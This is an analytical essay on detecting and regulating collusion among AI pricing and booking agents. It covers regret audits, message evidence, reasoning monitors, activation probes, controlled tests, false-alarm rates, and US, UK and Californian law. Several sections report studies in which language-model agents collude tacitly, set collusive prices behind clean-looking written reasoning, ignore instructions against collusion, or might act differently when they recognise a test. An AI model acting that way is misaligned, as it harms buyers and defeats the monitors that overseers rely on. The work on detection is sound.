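*Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) describes a conflict in the economic literature, where better information can help buyers choose well or help sellers raise prices together. Which effect is stronger depends partly on who uses the information. A comparison site that most drill buyers check every week makes undercutting more profitable, while a data feed that only the shops' agents read mostly makes it easier to punish.

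### Inspection that protects a principal

The traveller's agent could use inspection to avoid hotels that pay referral fees to the agent's own vendor. If the hotel's agent had to show a certificate naming its owner, its vendor and any such payments, an agent loyal to the traveller could choose another hotel.

This works without revealing anyone's model, but someone independent has to check the certificate, which must cover both the tool vendor and the model provider. The traveller also needs another hotel to choose. A vendor that takes the hotel's money has little reason to build the traveller an agent that refuses to book that hotel, so a separate program from another company would have to make the check.

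An agent may also need to prove that its principal has authorised the deal. The traveller could sign a digital authorisation that the hotel can verify but not forge, so the hotel would know that she can't later disown the booking. Vendors would need a common format for these authorisations and a way to cancel outdated ones. Without a way to cancel, the agent in the earlier server purchase could still have shown a valid authorisation for 20,000 dollars after its owner had lowered the limit to 10,000.

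The proof must not reveal her reservation price, as an authorisation for "up to 200 dollars" would. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular price is within a limit without revealing the limit, but the hotel could still find the limit by asking about one price after another. If the hotel knows that her limit is a whole number of dollars between 120 and 247, seven yes-or-no answers are enough. Her agent should therefore give the proof only for a price it has already decided to accept.

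Finally, an agent could report an offer to collude. If agents sign their messages, an agent that receives a proposal to charge 2.05 can forward it, and the sender can't plausibly deny writing it. The vendors need to agree on signatures and on where to send reports, but they can keep their models and instructions private. But the sender may avoid the signed channel or make the proposal through its prices.

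The receiving agent also needs a reason to report. Joining the cartel would earn its owner an extra 0.12 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth about 1.2 in total, or nearly 15 rounds of competitive profit. An agent told only to maximise profit will keep quiet unless reporting brings a comparable reward or silence carries a comparable risk.

A mix of vendors helps more clearly with exposing collusion than with prices. Suppose one agent in five would report an offer to collude. A shop that writes to three rivals with unrelated agents faces a 49 percent chance that at least one will report it. If all three rivals run the same model with the same instructions, they may all report or all stay silent, and the chance could be as low as 20 percent. The protection disappears if the shop can read its rivals' instructions first, because it can then write only to those that won't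 report.

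## What an outside auditor can detect

If no agent reports the offer to charge 2.05, someone outside the drill market has to discover the collusion. That could be a competition authority, the marketplace where the shops sell, or a firm hired to examine the shops. Five kinds of evidence could help, and different companies hold that evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Who holds it |
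|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and profits | A seller keeps passing up profitable price cuts | Why the seller does so | Anyone can see posted prices, but sales and costs are the seller's |
| Messages | An offer to collude and the reply | Coordination through prices alone | Both agents' vendors, or whoever runs the channel |
| Written reasoning | A plan to avoid a price war | Anything the agent does without writing it down | The tool vendor or model provider |
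| Model internals | Activity that resembles known colluders' | Collusion unlike the training examples | The model provider, or anyone running an open-weight model |
| Controlled tests | How an agent responds to a price cut | Situations the auditor did not try | Whoever can run a copy of the agent |

### Prices and the regret audit

Posted prices are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a price of 1.60 could result from collusion or from drills becoming more expensive to make. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking whether each seller could have earned more by charging a different price. A competitive seller charges roughly the most profitable price it can, given what its rivals charge. A seller that helps to hold a high price keeps giving up the profit it could make by undercutting its rivals, and its sales record can reveal this.

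They measure the lost profit as calibrated regret. The auditor takes all the days on which a shop charged a particular price and finds the replacement price that would have earned the most on those days, with customers and rivals' prices unchanged. After doing this for every price the shop used, the auditor averages the gains over the whole record:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

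Here *T* is the number of days, *p*ₜ is the price on day *t*, and *u*ₜ(*p*) is the profit the shop would have made that day at price *p*. The rule σ replaces each price with another one or leaves it unchanged. Suppose one drill shop's record covers 100 days, and all four shops charged the same price as each other every day.

| Price charged | Days | Profit per day | Best replacement | Profit with it | Gain per day |
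|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 40 | 0.081 | None | 0.081 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 40 | 0.143 | 1.42 | 0.164 | 0.021 |
| 2.05 | 20 | 0.201 | 1.60 | 0.355 | 0.154 |

The shop's calibrated regret is (40 × 0.021 + 20 × 0.154) / 100, or about 0.039 a day. It earned 0.130 a day on average, so better prices would have earned it about 30 percent more. Any seller makes mistakes while it learns, but a good algorithm's regret shrinks towards zero as the record grows. A seller passes the audit if its regret is below a set threshold.

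The calculation ignores the price war that a price cut might have started. A shop could object that undercutting its rivals on Monday would have lost it money on Tuesday, but Hartline and colleagues regard high prices kept up for this reason as collusive. The audit comes close to the kind of order that Judge Breyer thought a court could hardly give, though it gives sellers a number they can check in their own data.

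A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole record. In the example, that price is about 1.47 and the regret is 0.031. Hartline and colleagues show that a colluding seller can have zero external regret. In their example, two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. Instead, both charge 0.66, except that the first seller charges 0.30 to buyers it recognises as valuing both products at 0.50 or less.

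Their figures imply that the first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with any single price. But if it replaced only its 0.66 price with 0.60, it would earn 0.191. Calibrated regret detects this gain because it is computed separately for each price.

### What the seller has to record

An auditor can see what a shop sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The shop can help the auditor estimate this by occasionally choosing a price at random and recording the probabilities it used. If it charges 1.42 on a randomly selected 1 in 20 days, the auditor can multiply its total sales on those days by 20 to estimate what it would have sold by charging 1.42 every day.

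The original audit required every possible price to have some chance of being used in every round, so a competitive seller would fail if it never charged some prices, perhaps because it preferred 2.99 to 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement by assuming that an untried price would have sold as much as the record allows. For example, if a shop would have sold 30 drills at 1.40, it could have sold at most 30 at 1.45. The seller passes only if its regret is low even on this pessimistic assumption, so missing data makes it harder to pass. The method needs a lot of data, which makes it better suited to busy online markets than to a shop that sells a few drills a day.

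A bigger weakness is that the auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's costs, and the seller passes if any cost in that range would explain its prices. In the drill market, 1.60 would be the competitive price if a drill cost 1.27 to make instead of 1, and 2.05 would be competitive if it cost 1.75. An auditor who cannot rule out costs up to 1.30 would therefore clear four shops charging 1.60, but not four charging 2.05. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers. Their regret was high when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, and low when the range extended far above the true cost.

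The audit works well when sellers use different vendors, because the auditor can check one seller at a time without seeing its code or its rivals' data. It would also help assign blame in Lee's market, where Gemini shops lead and DeepSeek shops follow. At their average prices, a Gemini shop could have raised its profit from 0.17 to 0.25 by charging about 1.50, and a DeepSeek shop could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.26. Both would have substantial regret, so charging less than the leader would not protect the follower from blame.

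### What failing or passing proves

An audit that often accused competitive firms would discourage them from using good pricing software. Chassang and Ortner therefore favour "safe tests" in *Regulating Collusion* (2022). A competitive firm's probability of passing a safe test approaches 1 as data accumulate, whatever the costs and demand in its market. Many colluding firms may pass too, but a failure is strong evidence that the firm is not competing.

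Chassang and Ortner think such a failure could persuade a US judge to let a case proceed to discovery, when plaintiffs get access to the firms' internal documents. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2007, plaintiffs have needed more than parallel prices to reach discovery.

A firm can fail the audit without colluding, because it misjudges its rivals or makes other mistakes. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that learning algorithms can reach high prices either by learning to reward and punish or through statistical errors, and both leave regret. The GPT shops in Lee's experiment, whose prices drifted above the monopoly level, would fail badly. Hartline and colleagues see no harm in failing firms that don't collude, because a profit-seeking owner has little reason to keep software that prices badly. But a regulator who wants to prove collusion needs further evidence.

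A seller can pass by showing low regret even when the market is not competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that prices can end up near the monopoly level when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose regret shrinks towards zero, and a second seller sets its prices without responding to the first. The second seller makes no threats because it never reacts, yet the two can be in equilibrium, so neither would gain by switching to another algorithm.

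In a simpler example, which is not an equilibrium, three drill shops charge 2.05 whatever happens. The fourth learns to charge 1.60 and earns 0.355. It has no regret and would pass the audit, although its customers pay far more than 1.33.

The auditor therefore has to check every seller. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, sellers cannot all keep prices above the competitive level while their calibrated regret vanishes, so the seller that never responds would fail the check. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, adds that this outcome is not collusion, because one seller is competing and the other is not. It is not collusion under the definition used here either, since one seller's price never depends on what the other does. Buyers still overpay, and an auditor would need to examine how the sellers respond to each other to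 distinguish this outcome from collusion.

### Messages and private bargaining

A message that proposes a price is the clearest evidence of an agreement. When the agents come from different vendors, it is also easier to get than most other evidence, because the sender's and the recipient's vendors can each keep a copy, and an auditor may need only one of them to cooperate.

However, agents may not put their coordination into words. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used an environment, built by other researchers, in which agents colluded without being told to. The agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

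In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some members secretly tried to push through a bad decision. In 57 percent of attempts, none of the colluders argued for that decision in public before the vote. Even a reader with a record of every member's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of attempts when allowed to wrongly accuse 1 percent of honest committees.

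An AI monitor can also flag too many runs as collusion. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Carissa Cullen, one of the lead researchers, says Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every run when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

Private bargaining is even harder to audit. *When Two AI Agents Talk* (September 2026), a PYMNTS article, gives the example of agents bargaining over the last seat on a flight. Agencies can check the public prices of rival sellers, but these agents may bargain in private, keep no record, and communicate in a form people cannot read, which would leave enforcers without evidence to start an investigation.

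The hotel booking has the same problem. In the drill market, an auditor can follow four prices for months and compare them with a benchmark. The traveller's deal produces one price, and whether 195 dollars is suspicious depends on limits that both sides keep private. The regret audit does not help, because her agent made only one booking. The traveller sees a successful booking within her limit.

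The vendor of a customer's booking agent could look for a pattern across thousands of bookings, such as worse deals at hotels that pay the vendor a fee. But a vendor that takes such fees has little reason to look. An outside auditor could instead have two test customers ask the same agent for the same room, one with a spending limit of 160 dollars and the other with a limit of 200. If the second customer regularly pays more, the agent is probably revealing the limit or bargaining less hard when the limit is higher. The auditor would still need other evidence to show that the hotel's agent gave anything in return.

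### What the agent writes while it reasons

A pricing agent's written reasoning might include the goal of avoiding a price war. Lee and Park tested whether auditors can rely on this reasoning. For each of nine models, they compared the influences on price described in the agent's reasoning, such as its rival's last price, with those that statistical tests found in its behaviour. They scored a perfect match as 1.

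In markets with two sellers, GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.94, and still captured more than half of the extra profit from collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and had the second-lowest score, 0.68. Across all nine models, the scores had no clear relationship with collusion. An auditor therefore cannot rule out collusion just because an agent describes its own pricing accurately.

The full title of Lee and Park's paper goes further and says that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. Their results don't quite show that. The Claude models stated cooperative aims and priced accordingly, so someone reading their reasoning could have found the evidence. None of the six open models used cooperative language, and five of them priced so low that they earned less than the competitive profit. In this small sample, a search for cooperative language might have separated the two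 groups fairly well. In their conclusion, Lee and Park say only that such monitoring is not enough on its own.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, presents evidence that an agent's written reasoning can mislead. The researchers ran pricing agents on DeepSeek-R1 and adjusted the model's internal activity to move its behaviour anywhere from highly competitive to extremely collusive. They then asked seven other language models to judge how collusive the written reasoning was.

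The judges showed no sign of detecting the change. Riemer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.025 between the judges' ratings and the adjustment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The p-value is 0.867, so if there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 87 percent of the time. Together, the two figures suggest a sample of only about 50 ratings, which is enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

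The adjustment was also artificial, so it may have changed the agent's prices without passing through its normal reasoning. An agent that discovers collusion for itself might write more about it. The result shows that an agent can set collusive prices while its written reasoning looks clean, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

The owner's instructions are no better as evidence. Riemer and colleagues' agents kept prices high even when told not to collude, and some versions of that instruction led to even higher prices. In Keppo and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini instead cut its price almost to cost. An auditor who finds a ban on collusion in an agent's instructions still has to check what the agent does.

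### Looking inside the models

As a model writes a reply, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise patterns in them. Rose and colleagues trained probes on AI committees in which some members had instructions to collude. They then combined the scores of all agents in a group and applied the method to new situations in their benchmark, NARCBench.

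The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best method for each of four open-weight models scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game with hidden signals, even though the probes were trained only on committees. Results were less reliable on other new tasks, such as sabotaged code reviews. The probes also transferred only partly to environments where agents colluded without being told to.

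Mohsin and Rahman explain why those last environments might be difficult. In the original training data, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it. A probe trained by the published method could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). They also trained a better probe that separated the two groups perfectly. Its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, so it had mostly learned to recognise the instruction.

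This matters a great deal in pricing, because owners usually tell their agents to maximise profit and say nothing about collusion, so a probe trained to detect an instruction to collude would find nothing. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. This probe still scored 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. When they trained the goal of colluding into the model, so that no instruction mentioned it, their probes scored 0.995. The agents' decisions seem to leave traces, but nobody has shown that the probes can find tacit collusion between pricing agents.

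Probes are also harder to use in practice when the agents come from several vendors. Oxford Engineering notes that developers can access the activations of their own models, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model. In a drill market with Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek agents, an auditor would need activations from all four while they were setting prices. Three of the four providers keep their models closed, so the shops and their tool vendors could not supply those models' activations.

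Each model also needs its own probe, because the same number can mean different things inside different models. The auditor would have to put the four probes' scores on a common scale before comparing them. Mohsin and Rahman's main test avoided this problem because every agent ran on Qwen3-14B.

Providers could run the probes themselves and share only the scores, which would protect their models. A single provider could check its own agent without the others, since one of the simpler methods takes the highest score in the group. But the methods that look for a distinct subgroup need every agent's scores, and a provider might report that its own agent is the honest one.

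### Controlled tests

An auditor who can run a copy of an agent can test it, as Harrington suggested, without waiting for a revealing situation to arise. For example, the auditor could show a drill shop's agent 20 days on which all four shops charged 1.60, then a day on which one rival charged 1.50. The agent's next price would show whether it matches the cut, ignores it or goes much lower.

The auditor should test how agents respond to price increases as well as cuts, because the Q-learning sellers in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study often responded to both by lowering their prices. The auditor should also vary the partner, since Lee's DeepSeek agents colluded far more alongside Gemini than alongside copies of themselves.

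An auditor who tests a copy of a pricing agent without its memory might wrongly clear it, since erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in Cahyono's experiment. The auditor needs the exact model version, the instructions and the notes the agent had built up, which may be spread across the seller, the tool vendor and the model provider.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that tests can establish whether a pricing agent colludes. An agent can receive far more combinations of data than anyone could test, and the real market may differ from all the combinations tested. If an auditor runs 300 tests and sees no collusion, the true rate of collusion is probably below 1 percent, but only in situations like those tested. The agent may also avoid colluding only when it recognises a test. Hartline and colleagues, like Chassang and Ortner, point to Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that reduced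 emissions during official tests but not on the road.

Riemer and colleagues accept that no simulation captures a whole market, but they still want agents to pass behavioural tests before they set prices. They argue that simple simulations probably understate the risk of collusion, because real markets have predictable seasons and familiar competitors that make coordination easier. But real markets also have changing costs and new rivals, which make coordination harder, so the simulations could understate or overstate the risk.

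Auditors can make their tests more realistic and harder for the agent to recognise by replaying situations from the agent's own sales record and changing one price at a time. Lee and Park suggest a similar approach, which they call counterfactual probing, to check whether an agent's stated reasoning holds up when a competitor does something unexpected.

### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 markets, 100 of which are collusive. It sets its detector so that it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest markets, or 99 of 9,900. The table uses the detection rates from Mohsin and Rahman's committees, because no comparable figures exist for pricing agents.

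| Detector | Colluding markets caught | Honest markets flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by the published method | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Probe that mostly reads the instruction | 86 | 99 | 46% |

About 19 of every 20 alarms from the first probe would be wrong, even though its AUROC is 0.78. An auditor therefore needs to know how many colluders a detector catches at a low false-alarm rate, which AUROC alone does not show.

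Chassang and Ortner express legal standards of proof as odds. A US civil case requires guilt to be more likely than not, though they think courts in practice require odds closer to two to one. A criminal conviction requires odds of roughly ten to one. An alarm from the second probe gives odds of guilt of 45 to 99, which are too low even for a civil case.

A second test of a different kind would reduce false alarms. Suppose the authority runs controlled tests in all 144 flagged markets, and the tests catch 80 percent of colluders and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest sellers. About 36 colluding markets and 5 honest ones would remain flagged, so the odds of collusion would rise to about seven to one. However, the two tests together would miss 64 of the 100 colluding markets. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. An agent that merely prices badly might fail both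 a regret audit and a price-cut test, so failing both would be weaker evidence of collusion than the calculation implies.

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each daily check has a 1 percent chance of flagging an honest market, and the errors are independent, 97 percent of honest markets will trigger at least one alarm within a year. To address this, Rose and colleagues describe a method in which the auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each day, the auditor multiplies the score by the probability of that day's evidence under collusion, divided by its probability under honest behaviour. If the alarm sounds only when the score reaches 100, an honest market has at most a 1 percent chance of triggering it, however long the monitoring lasts.

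This protection delays detection. If a typical day of collusion multiplies the score by 1.05, the score takes about three months to reach 100, and buyers pay the higher price throughout.

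## Disclosure and auditing requirements

An auditor can follow a market for three months only if someone has kept the prices, messages and instructions from that period and will hand them over. At present, shops, tool vendors and model providers mostly decide for themselves whether to keep and share these records. Existing laws do little to change this. They mainly restrict how sellers use competitors' data, and the strictest disclosure duties apply only to companies that have settled lawsuits. Nearly all the duties that would reveal how AI agents behave are still proposals.

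### What agents would tell each other

None of the laws discussed below requires a hotel's agent to tell a traveller's agent who owns it or what it is authorised to agree to. *Institutional AI* describes a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues that would require this disclosure. Each agent in a market would have a permanent identity secured by a cryptographic key and a record of its activity that nobody could alter. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would check that the agent stayed within its task.

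Permanent identities matter because agents are easy to replace. If a marketplace bans a shop's agent for proposing a cartel, the owner can start an identical agent under a new name within minutes. An identity tied to the owner would prevent this, but rivals could also use that identity to look up who undercut them last year. A marketplace can avoid this problem by checking sellers' identities itself and hiding them from competitors. A traveller and a hotel don't compete, so they can safely learn more about each other.

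A shared record of agents' activity is harder to arrange. *Institutional AI* cites Ko and colleagues on two obstacles: agents from different companies have no party that they all trust, and privacy and other laws limit how much anyone can collect in one place. Each vendor could instead keep its own log and send an outside body a daily hash, a short code computed from the log's contents. Changing one word of the log would change the code, so an auditor reading the log a year later could tell whether the vendor had edited it. The hash can't show that the vendor recorded everything, but the auditor can check for missing messages between two vendors' agents by comparing the vendors' logs.

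### What vendors would tell consumers

A traveller booking a room through an AI agent most needs to know whether anyone else pays the agent's vendor. Before she books, the agent could tell her that its vendor earns a 20-dollar fee on the room at 195 dollars and nothing on a similar room at 160. She would learn more from that than from a general notice that the vendor may earn commissions.

Existing consumer law may cover part of this. Lander & Rogers point out that in Australia, a company that promises its shopping agent will choose "good value" products must ensure the promise isn't false or misleading. A vendor that makes such a promise while taking fees from hotels could be breaking the law. But the rule applies to what vendors claim, so it may not cover a vendor that says nothing about how its agent chooses.

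Rules could also require a vendor to disclose that the hotel's agent runs on the same model as the traveller's. This would be a weak warning of collusion, because experiments with rival sellers haven't shown that agents sharing a model reliably collude more, and nobody has properly tested agents on opposite sides of a deal. Disclosing that one company operates both agents would be more useful, since that company would hold both sides' negotiating limits.

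The main American proposal, the U.S. Congress' *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, would require sellers with at least $5 million in annual revenue to tell customers before they buy if an algorithm set or recommended the price, and whether prices differ between customers. If another company developed or distributed the tool, the seller would have to name it. The traveller would learn that the hotel's price might be tailored to her, but nothing about her own agent. The phrase "developed or distributed" also leaves it unclear whether a merchant using Amazon's Seller Assistant could name Amazon and leave out Anthropic.

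### What sellers would tell an authority

The same bill would let the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand a report on any pricing algorithm from anyone who uses or distributes it. The firm would have 30 days to explain:

- who developed the algorithm and who distributes it
- whether it sets prices on its own or a person reviews them
- what rules or processes it follows
- what data it uses, including training data, and how often it collects them
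- whether it charges different customers different prices, and on what basis
- what the firm has changed since it received the request.

A senior executive would have to certify the report under penalty of perjury. The agencies would have to keep it confidential.

Suppose the four drill shops receive such a request. Each could truthfully answer that it uses a language model, that the model sets prices without review, that its instruction is to maximise long-run profit, and that it sees its own sales and its rivals' posted prices. The four reports would be much the same whether the price was 1.33 or 1.60. The authority could use them to decide which shops to test and which vendors to contact, but they wouldn't show collusion. The list doesn't include message logs or past prices, though the agencies could demand those in a formal investigation. The shops also couldn't describe the model's training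 data, which only its provider knows.

The bill would also ban pricing algorithms that use, or were trained on, competitors' nonpublic data. If two competitors used such an algorithm, a court would presume that they had agreed to restrain trade. A seller that only used the algorithm could avoid the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that it did not know about the data or could not reasonably have known. These rules would make hub-and-spoke cases much easier to prove, but they would not cover four shops whose agents come from different vendors and watch each other's public prices.

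Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight co-sponsors introduced the bill in January 2025, after an almost identical version in 2024. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*. DLA Piper's *The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act* (2025), a law firm alert, objects that the bill has drafting faults and conflicts with existing antitrust law. The bill does define a pricing algorithm broadly, as any computational process that uses data to recommend a price, which would seem to include a spreadsheet.

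Greystar, an American landlord that manages more than 820,000 rental units, already has a limited disclosure duty. It settled a federal case over rent-setting software in August 2025, and Courthouse News reports that a judge has approved the settlement. Greystar must stop using software that relies on nonpublic data to recommend rents, and must tell the federal government which product it uses instead. If every seller had to report its pricing software, an authority would have the list of tools that researchers lacked for German petrol stations.

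### California's law and its first use in court

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, could bring more evidence to light, although it doesn't require sellers to disclose anything in advance. It helps plaintiffs reach the stage of a lawsuit where firms have to hand over internal documents. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a complaint under the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers.

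AB 325 also bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. The definition, which California's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight (2025) quoted in a letter to the fuel industry, covers any technology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. It isn't limited to nonpublic data, so a shared tool that uses posted drill prices could qualify, though the plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement.

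California's amended antitrust law is much less useful against agents from different vendors. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* notes that an algorithm is common only if it has at least two users. Paul, Weiss adds that businesses with their own proprietary tools are unaffected. Four shops with four separate tools would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however high their prices. If two of the tools ran on the same model, a court would have to decide whether the shops were using a common algorithm.

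In 2026, drivers sued several fuel retailers and Kalibrate, which sells fuel-pricing software, in one of the first cases to rely on AB 325. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that they claim stations using the software overcharged by as much as 22 cents a gallon for gasoline and 33 cents for diesel. The Daily Journal gives different figures from the plaintiffs' side, with prices six cents higher than at stations without the software, rising to 30 cents higher in areas where many stations use it. According to the complaint, each extra cent costs California drivers about $134 million a year.

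An overcharge that grows with adoption would fit the German evidence, where margins rose only when all local competitors used pricing software. But these are allegations, and stations in high-adoption areas may differ in other ways. The plaintiffs are suing only under state law, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*, and the court appears not to have ruled by early October 2026. A broader California bill, SB 295, would have banned tools that process competitors' data to coordinate prices, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. AGORA's *California SB 295 (California Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025)* lists the bill as defunct.

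### Audits that someone can already demand

RealPage, the largest US supplier of software that recommends apartment rents, now has to accept something close to a compulsory audit. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that it did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. WSOC-TV reports that a North Carolina judge has since approved the deal, and MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the approval to May 2026.

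The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) requires RealPage to pay for a monitor, which the department selects with the court's approval. The monitor can inspect the software's code, find out how RealPage trains its models and how they calculate rents, and interview staff. It reports to the department every year for three years, a term the department can extend by up to 18 months. RealPage may not retaliate against employees who talk to the monitor.

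RealPage must also change its software, which can no longer use competing landlords' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day, it must allow equally large increases and decreases. This matters because a tool that lets rents rise faster than they fall can push up prices even without confidential data. RealPage also may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.

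Opinions differ on how much this achieves. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government defended the deal in court against criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". The terms apply to RealPage but not to other suppliers of pricing software. They also allow the use of public data, so a monitor with full access to a tool's code could find it compliant even if the tool had learned to keep rents high by tracking advertised prices.

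Federal law on shared tools is also unsettled. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp contrasts the RealPage litigation with a 2025 case in which a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used the same pricing software. The hotels could reject its recommendations but usually followed them, much as Amazon's merchants do with Seller Assistant. Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong. He also describes a July 2026 settlement with Willow Bridge, another property manager, that goes beyond price-fixing and restricts exchanges of pricing information between landlords.

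In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) relies on advice to businesses and incentives to report cartels. It suggests that firms audit the data and methods behind their pricing tools, test how prompt wording changes the results, and consider adding explicit bans on collusion to tools built on language models. It doesn't require firms to submit their findings. Its leniency policy, which offers lighter treatment to firms that report their own part in a cartel, now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Anyone who tells the CMA about illegal cartel activity can receive up to £250,000.

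If an engineer at a tool vendor discovers that rivals' data flow through the product, that reward gives the engineer a good reason to report it. But if two agents fix a price by message and no person reads the messages, nobody knows enough to report it. A vendor could scan its agents' messages for price proposals and alert the owners, who would then know enough to confess.

Australia has only suggestions so far. Lander & Rogers report that the Australian AI Safety Institute has suggested restricting what agents may communicate and share, monitoring prices for patterns of collusion, and requiring agents to be tested.

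### A ban in the prompt and a penalty from outside

The CMA's advice to write anti-collusion rules into prompts is easy to follow, and *Institutional AI* tested how well such rules work in a simulated market where two firms sell the same two products. Each firm chooses how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition for it.

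The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairs, three with the same model on both sides and three with models from different providers. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition. In one condition, the firms had no rule against collusion. In another, their prompts banned collusion and market division, but nothing enforced the ban.

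The last condition added enforcement from outside the agents:

1. A simple program examined the public record of output for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output in the same direction at once.
2. When the signs passed a fixed threshold, the program opened a case.
3. A second program applied the penalty laid down in a public rulebook. It began with a warning and moved on to fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market.
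4. Both firms received a notice in their next prompt with their current status and advice on how to recover it.
5. The system recorded the case, the evidence and the penalty in a log to which it could only add entries.

A firm could earn credits towards a lower fine once the market became less divided. The programs directly changed a firm's output only during a suspension.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of market division) to 4 (severe division). They counted only specialisation and concentration beyond what competing firms with the same costs would show.

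| Models | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast (both firms) | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini (both firms) | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (both firms) | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
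| Average of all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. It seems to have helped when both firms ran Grok and to have made things worse when both ran GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairs. Without a rule, the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the same-model pairs 2.98, so mixing providers didn't help.

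The firms avoided penalties in only nine of the 90 runs with enforcement. Across all 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it first acted after about five rounds on average. The agents therefore seem to have changed course mostly because they were repeatedly penalized for collusion, and rules without prompt penalties might have had much less effect.

The results probably overstate how much buyers would gain. The detector and the score both measure specialisation and concentration, so agents that learned to avoid detection would also get a better score. If both firms halved their output of both products, prices would rise, but the score would show no collusion because neither firm would specialise or dominate a product. The firms' total profit fell by 16 percent with enforcement, but that includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much prices dropped. The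 firms also learned from the notices what the detector measured, which may account for some of the effect.

The researchers give a simple condition for deterrence:

$$p \times S \geq \Delta\pi$$

Here *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the drill market, a shop gains 0.12 a day by charging 2.05 instead of 1.33. If each day of collusion had a 5 percent chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty would have to cost 2.4 to offset that gain, or about 12 days of profit at the monopoly price.

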